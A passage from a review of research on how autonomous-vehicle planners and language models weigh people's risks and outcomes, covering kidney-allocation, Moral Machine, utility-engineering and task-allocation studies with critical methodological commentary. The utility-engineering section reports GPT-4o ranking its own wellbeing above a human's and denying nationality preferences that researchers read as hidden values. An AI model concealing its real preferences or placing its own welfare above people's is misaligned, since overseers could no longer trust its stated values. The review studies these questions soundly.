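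Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective planner raised the car's risk cost by 7.45% to 8.71% and reduced the cost for each other road user by 8.4% to 22.28%. The altruistic planner, which ignored the risk to the car's own passengers, had the highest total risk cost because it put so much risk on the car.

These percentages describe estimated risk, not injuries. If a driver becomes more certain about what the car will do, her risk falls in this model even if the car follows exactly the same path. Her certainty is still useful, because a surprised driver may brake or swerve dangerously. But the other vehicles in the simulations never reacted to the car, so the study could not measure that benefit. The model also assumes that other road users are right on average about the car's plan and differ only in how sure they are, which doesn't fit a driver who is unaware of the car.

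### Learning to keep risk low

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, use reinforcement learning to train an agent called EthicAR. They keep Geisslinger's harm formula and the terms for average risk, equality and worst harm, but leave out responsibility. The agent earns rewards for speed, progress and reaching its destination, and it has to keep its expected ethical cost *D* below a limit η:

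$$\max_\pi J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(\pi)\le\eta$$

Li and Okhrin trained the agent on 1,300 scenarios from Waymo's recordings in American cities and tested it on 75 others. Dangerous moments were so rare in the recordings that the agent had trouble learning from them, so they replayed the most informative ones more often. A selfish version of the agent counted only the car's own risk.

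| Cost limit | Own risk, selfish | Own risk, ethical | Others' risk, selfish | Others' risk, ethical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.041 | 0.029 | 0.099 | 0.071 |
| 0.75 | 0.044 | 0.031 | 0.157 | 0.088 |
| 1.0 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 0.119 | 0.099 |

An agent trained without any risk cost scored 0.082 for itself and 0.398 for others. Even the selfish agent was much safer for other people than this one, probably because avoiding a collision usually protects both sides. In one test, EthicAR stayed behind a cyclist on a narrow road with oncoming traffic, while the other agents tried to overtake.

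Li and Okhrin conclude that ethical driving also protects the car better than selfish driving. Their figures support this at the two stricter limits, but at the loosest limit selfish driving protected the car better. The comparison may be uneven because the ethical cost adds three terms, so the same limit may be stricter for the ethical agent. Results also varied widely between scenarios. At the strictest limit, for example, the ethical agent's average risk to others was 0.071, with a standard deviation of 0.074.

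The training also used the paths that pedestrians and cyclists actually took, with some random error added, instead of predictions. A car on the road would not have that information. And since the agent learns its behaviour in advance, an engineer who wants to know why it overtook someone cannot simply compare the costs of the available trajectories, as she could with Geisslinger's planner.

### What the rules require

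Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, compares two sets of rules for emergencies. United Nations Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane and hand control back to a human when necessary. If a collision is imminent, such a car may swerve only under three conditions:

- Swerving is at least as safe for the occupants and other road users as braking.
- It doesn't cause a collision with anyone in the car's predicted path.
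- It doesn't force a vehicle in the next lane to brake harder than it can manage.

The first condition could apply to road users' total risk or to each person's risk. Suppose that swerving lowers a pedestrian's risk from 0.3 to 0 and raises a cyclist's from 0 to 0.1. A planner that minimises total risk would swerve, but a rule that protects each person separately would require it to brake.

The German Act on Autonomous Driving of 2021 applies to vehicles that need no human driver within their area of operation. It requires accident-avoidance systems designed to avoid and reduce harm, give human life the highest priority, and not distinguish between people by personal features when harm to human life is unavoidable. Geisslinger's planner fits the last requirement because its harm formula omits personal features. As Hölzer describes them, neither set of rules specifies a maximum acceptable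 risk or a weight for equality.

Hölzer thinks that cars should brake by default in an emergency. A car that swerves may encounter people it hasn't detected, and if it leaves the road it may roll over or hit an obstacle. He argues that braking is the best way to reduce risk until cars can estimate such dangers reliably. Hölzer works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, which would benefit from a simple rule, but he wrote the article as a doctoral student and says the views are his own.

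His argument is convincing where the estimates are poor, and they may be poorest for those who most need protection. Children are harder for sensors to detect because they are small, and a planner assigns no risk to a child they miss. But braking by default applies only when a crash is imminent, so it doesn't determine how much room a car should leave a cyclist, and neither do these two rules.

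## How language models weigh people's outcomes

A language model is a program that learns patterns from huge amounts of text and produces text in reply to a prompt. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT will often say which of two patients should get a kidney, although nobody has given them a table of moral weights. Researchers infer the weights from the models' answers, much as Kim and colleagues did from people's choices on the Moral Machine. The researchers ask a model to choose one outcome from each of many pairs, repeat the questions, and work out how much each feature of the outcomes changes its choices. They can then compare the results with those of people who faced the same pairs.

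If a model answers the same question 100 times and chooses the younger patient 75 times, the split shows only how random its answers are, whereas the same split among 100 people answering once each would show that they disagree.

### Nine models and one kidney

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, gave nine language models the choices that people had made in earlier kidney experiments. Fetzer (2026), in *Who gets the kidney?*, reports that researchers at Pennsylvania State University led the study and presented it in June 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness in computing. The models, which date from 2024 and 2025, were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B.

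In the first experiment, the patients differed in age, drinking and number of dependants. Each model answered the same 14 questions 60 times. When only age or drinking differed, the models mostly chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker, as most people did. When only the number of dependants differed, GPT-4o and both DeepSeek models favoured the patient with more dependants, while Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the one with fewer.

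The second experiment reused the eight patients from Freedman and colleagues' survey, in all 28 pairs. The table shows how often each patient won.

| Age | Drinking | Other health | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Light | Healthy | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 30 | Light | Past cancer | 77% | 81% | 85% | 83% |
| 30 | Heavy | Healthy | 63% | 72% | 43% | 60% |
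| 70 | Light | Healthy | 56% | 47% | 68% | 58% |
| 30 | Heavy | Past cancer | 44% | 53% | 34% | 42% |
| 70 | Light | Past cancer | 36% | 31% | 51% | 41% |
| 70 | Heavy | Healthy | 24% | 16% | 11% | 16% |
| 70 | Heavy | Past cancer | 6% | 0% | 7% | 1% |

People gave age the most weight, but they still ranked a healthy 70-year-old who drank little above a 30-year-old who was less healthy and drank more. DeepSeek-R1's four highest-ranked patients were all 30, and Llama's four were all light drinkers. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked the patients in the same order as people did.

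Dickerson and colleagues compare the DeepSeek and Llama patterns to a strict order of priority, in which no amount of a lower-ranked feature can make up for a higher-ranked one. Ordinary weights would also fit the data. If youth counts for 4 points, light drinking for 2 and good health for 1, the younger patient is always chosen. The experiment used only the ages 30 and 70, so it can't show whether DeepSeek-R1 would put a 30-year-old heavy drinker ahead of a 31-year-old light drinker.

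The priorities also depended on the conversation history. The models could see their earlier questions and answers, as a person in a survey would remember them. When Dickerson and colleagues removed this history, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku put age first instead of drinking. Llama 3.3 70B also stopped putting drinking first. When a young heavy drinker competed with an old light drinker in the same health, Llama chose whichever one the prompt called "Patient A". If a hospital tested a model in one long conversation and then used it in separate ones, the model's priorities could differ from those the hospital had approved.

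They also varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and report that most models changed their choice on the same two of the 14 questions. This is weak evidence of instability, because the rows for those two questions look swapped in the published figures for several models. For these models, the choices at the lowest and highest temperatures agree with each other and are the reverse of those at the normal setting.

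In a third experiment, the models judged the clear and close pairs from Boerstler and colleagues' study of repeated questions. They agreed with people on the clear pairs but often went against the majority on the close ones. They gave more weight than people did to years of life gained and hours of work after the transplant, and less to waiting time and obesity. Going against a narrow majority is not a serious error, but consistently favouring patients who can work longer hours would matter over thousands of decisions.

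### Flipping a coin

In the first experiment, 17.3% of people's answers differed from the majority's choice, while a model's answers differed from its own usual choice 0.2% to 6.2% of the time. Dickerson and colleagues conclude that models hide the disagreement found among people. This is a fair concern when a single model advises many hospitals, but it doesn't mean the models are more rigid than a person, since Boerstler's respondents also hardly ever changed their answers when a choice was clear.

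The coin flip is better evidence because one respondent or one model can choose it in a single answer. When the options included "Flip a coin", people chose it fairly evenly across the scenarios, and the models hardly ever chose it. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often of the models, but still much less than people did. Dickerson and colleagues then replaced the coin with other ways of not choosing, such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" and "I need more information", and the models still rarely picked them.

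People may flip a coin because they think the patients have equal claims or, as Hosseini suggested to Fetzer, because they do not want to be the one who decides. The second reason is closer to a policy preference than to a moral weight. A model could copy how often people flip a coin without having either reason.

Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four smaller models, meaning they trained them further, on 3,960 decisions by 132 people to make the models' decisions more like people's. The best of the four, Qwen 3 14B, then predicted 77% of people's other decisions, up from 58%, and 66% when a coin flip was possible, up from 45%. A decision tree, a simple program that sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, reached 78% and 64% with the same data.

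The fine-tuned models did predict coin flips, but often in the wrong cases. In more than 60% of the cases where the models predicted a flip, the person had chosen a patient, and the models missed over 75% of the flips that people made. Some of these errors were unavoidable because the prompt didn't identify the person whose answer the model had to predict.

When given 20 of a person's past choices, GPT-4o predicted their next 20 with 57.2% accuracy, down from 60.5% without those examples. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 choices got 82.4% right, so the examples contained enough information to make better predictions.

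### Language models and the Moral Machine

Takemoto (2023), in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, turned the Moral Machine website's pictures into written descriptions and gave them to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. Each model had to answer "Case 1" or "Case 2". GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were closest to the human averages, though GPT-4 had stronger preferences than people did for humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones, and law-abiding pedestrians over those breaking the law.

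PaLM 2 slightly favoured saving the smaller group. When Takemoto asked for its reasons, the reply was often "Because this will result in the death of fewer people", although more people would die. An estimated weight can therefore reflect a misunderstanding of the question. A designer who took the result at face value would conclude that the model put a negative value on extra lives, when it may have confused the group that dies with the group that lives.

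The estimates also leave out the dilemmas that a model refuses to answer. The smaller version of Llama 2 gave a usable answer about 80% of the time, but a larger version almost never did, so Takemoto dropped it.

bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, extended the test to 52 models released up to late 2024. Among models with openly available weights, the larger ones tended to be closer to people. Newer versions weren't consistently closer than older ones, and some updates reversed a preference:

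- Early versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash had an AMCE of −0.7 for sparing pedestrians over passengers, and a later version had 0.7. The share of choices that spared the pedestrians therefore rose from roughly 15% to 85%.
- GPT-3.5 strongly favoured people who crossed legally in March 2023, with an AMCE of 0.7. From June 2023 the figure was close to zero.
- Claude 3 Opus favoured passengers, less fit people and people of lower status, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured pedestrians.

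The reversals between versions, from putting passengers first to putting pedestrians first, look more like side effects of training than company decisions. Results for one version therefore can't be assumed to hold for the next.

Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, asked whether the language of the question matters. They translated 460 dilemmas into 107 languages and gave them to 19 models, including GPT-3, GPT-4, GPT-4o mini and several versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. For six features, they recorded how often the model spared the first group, such as humans rather than pets. The misalignment score is the distance between the model's six shares and those of people:

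$$\text{MIS}=\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\big(p_k^{\text{human}}-p_k^{\text{model}}\big)^2}$$

A distance of zero is a perfect match with people, and the largest possible distance is about 2.45. Only Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 8B had distances below 0.6. GPT-4o mini was furthest from people, mainly because it nearly always gave the same answer on each feature. For example, it chose to save humans over pets every time.

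The score penalises consistency. Using the global human averages from the original experiment, a model that always sided with the majority would score about 0.80, while one that tossed a coin for every dilemma would score about 0.50, roughly the same as the best models. These figures are approximate because Jin and colleagues compared models with each country's own averages, but they show that a low score doesn't make a model a good guide to what most people want. The majority-following model would be a better choice for a car or a hospital that needs one answer per case.

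The score varied by language. For Llama 3.1 70B, it was 0.38 in Chinese, 0.58 in English and 0.68 in Spanish. In Georgian and Filipino, the model gave animals more weight than in most other languages. For most models, the score had no clear relation to the language's number of speakers. Some of the variation may come from machine translation, although Jin and colleagues had people check the translations in 44 languages.

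They also tested two Llama models in 14 languages on five rewordings of each question. At least four of the five versions got the same answer in 76% of cases. In the other 24%, the choice depended heavily on the wording.

### Exchange rates between lives

The Moral Machine compares groups of at most five. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wanted a scale for comparing any two outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the right to own property. They presented 23 models with pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, asked which state of the world each model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" in reply. They asked about each pair in both orders and pooled the answers, so a model that always replied "A" would appear indifferent.

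They then fitted a utility to each outcome. In their model, the utility of an outcome *x* varies around an average $m_x$ with variance $v_x$. To predict a choice between *x* and *y*, they compare the gap between the averages with how much the two utilities vary:

$$z=\frac{m_x-m_y}{\sqrt{v_x+v_y}}$$

The normal distribution's S-shaped curve, which Noothigattu and colleagues also used, then turns *z* into the probability of choosing *x*. If the averages are 1 and 0.4 and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses *x* about 73% of the time.

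These utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller models. Larger models' preferences also formed fewer cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that these models have value systems in a meaningful sense. The evidence does show that the models' answers under this procedure are more consistent than random answers would be.

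To compare lives, they varied the number *N* of each type *X* and fitted a curve:

$$U_X(N)=a_X\ln N+b_X$$

An exchange rate is how many of one type of thing have the same utility as one of another type. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives had the same utility as one Japanese life. Lives in the United States ranked below lives in China, which ranked below lives in Pakistan. In another comparison, which used health-adjusted years of life, GPT-4o's own wellbeing ranked above that of a middle-class American.

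These ratios are sensitive to the curve. If two countries' curves have the same slope *a* and are 2.3 apart in utility, the exchange rate is $e^{2.3/a}$.

| Slope | Exchange rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3 to 1 |
| 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 99 to 1 |

A flat slope means the model's choices depend little on how many people are involved, so a modest preference for one country produces an enormous exchange rate. A ratio of ten to one could therefore come from strong favouritism or from weak sensitivity to the number of people. Mazeika and colleagues report that the curves often fit very well, but a good fit doesn't show which explanation is correct.

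Like the Moral Machine, the experiment forced a choice, so GPT-4o could not answer that nationality shouldn't matter. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny having a preference between nationalities when asked directly, and they treat the denial as hiding its real values. But people who save a child when they have to choose often want a car to ignore age, and a model's two kinds of answer could differ in the same way.

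The result holds despite this objection. When the numbers are unequal, a model can ignore nationality by choosing the larger group. If GPT-4o had always done so, the curves for different countries would have been the same, but they differed, so something about the countries affected its answers. It is harder to tell how much the effect depends on the wording, because pooling answers from several versions of a question can hide disagreement between them. In the kidney experiments, the order of priority changed when the model could no longer see its earlier answers, so a precise exchange rate between nationalities calls for more caution than the finding that some bias exists.

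### Dividing work among recipients

*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tests how a language model distributes questions among 12 recipients, which are smaller language models of varying ability. The allocating model hands out one question at a time. If a recipient fails, it can give the question to another. The benchmark has 63 sets of 50 questions, and each run lasts about 100 rounds.

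Efficiency is the number of correct answers divided by their cost, which depends on how much text the recipients produce. Fairness is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. If recipient *j* gets $x_j$ tasks, and there are *n* recipients with an average of $\bar x$ tasks, then

$$\text{Gini}=\frac{\sum_j\sum_k|x_j-x_k|}{2n^2\bar x},\qquad \text{Score}=(1-\text{Gini})\times\text{Efficiency}$$

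Three recipients with 6, 3 and 0 tasks would have a Gini coefficient of 0.44 and a fairness of 0.56. Shi and colleagues multiply the two measures so that an allocator can't score well by neglecting one of them.

They ranked 20 models and also tried some simple rules. The table shows a selection.

| Rank | Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
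| 3 | Kimi K2 | 0.637 | 47.61 | 28.48 |
| 5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.490 | 68.93 | 27.98 |
| 6 | GPT-4.1 | 0.483 | 61.65 | 27.59 |
| 19 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.444 | 46.79 | 18.66 |
| 20 | GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |
| – | Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| – | Whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| – | Recipients with the best returns so far | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |

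Shi and colleagues conclude that most models are utilitarian by default and accept severe inequality for the sake of efficiency, but their baselines suggest otherwise. Random choice scored higher than 15 of the 20 models, and two simple rules scored higher than all of them. GPT-5 was much less fair than random choice and only a little more efficient. The rule that favoured good returns was almost three times as efficient as GPT-5, so an allocator designed only for efficiency should have done far better than GPT-5 did.

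Poor judgement explains the low scores at least as well as utilitarian values do. At the start, each allocator saw a rating of every recipient's general ability. Several of the lowest-ranked models kept relying on these ratings even when the results contradicted them. The models also saw only the three most recent turns, which may have made it harder to learn who was performing well.

"Utilitarian" is also an imprecise label. The benchmark measures a recipient's welfare by the number of tasks it gets, so the utilitarian sum would be the total tasks handed out. That total rises when recipients fail, because the allocator hands out the same question again. Efficiency measures the group's output, which is closer to an employer's interest than to the workers' welfare.

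The prompts made a clear difference. When Shi and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3 to explain each choice in a single sentence, its fairness fell from 0.59 to 0.45 while its efficiency rose. They also tried four ways of encouraging fairness on the five highest-ranked and five lowest-ranked models. These were the average changes:

| Added to the prompt | Fairness | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
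| A reward for equal shares | +0.08 | −7.28 | +1.38 |
| A penalty for inequality | +0.08 | −6.26 | +1.52 |
| Evidence and social norms | +0.03 | −2.69 | +0.63 |
| Fairness as a value in itself | +0.02 | −1.03 | +0.48 |

The threat of a penalty raised Claude Sonnet 4's fairness by 0.23, to about 0.72. An organisation could therefore change who gets the work by adding a few lines to a prompt that the recipients never see.

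### From answers to actions

A model that favours light drinkers in a survey may not do so when it manages a waiting list. Mazeika and colleagues took a step towards testing this by asking open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. That is good evidence that the utilities aren't just a product of the A-or-B format, but a question about saving a painting is still hypothetical.

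Dickerson and colleagues cite two other studies from 2025 that found gaps between what models say they value and what they decide. The allocation benchmark comes closer to the work of an agent, because each choice affects the next. Shi and colleagues recorded what the models did but did not compare it with the models' stated views on how to divide the work. A direct test would have a model choose between pairs of patients, then run a simulated waiting list with the same kinds of patients while also reading records and keeping track of earlier decisions.

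Developers can also try to change how a model weighs people's outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a synthetic citizens' assembly, built from profiles in US census data, and report that its political bias fell, including on new questions. The result shows that retraining can move a model's preferences towards a chosen target. Because the assembly was synthetic, it does not show that real citizens would endorse that target.

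Dickerson and colleagues recommend that a system advising on decisions like kidney allocation show several defensible choices with their frequencies, let the model decline to choose, and state whose values it represents. The last requirement is the hardest to meet with their own fine-tuned models, which learned from 132 people's judgments of imaginary patients. A doctor who used one would be getting those people's moral weights.
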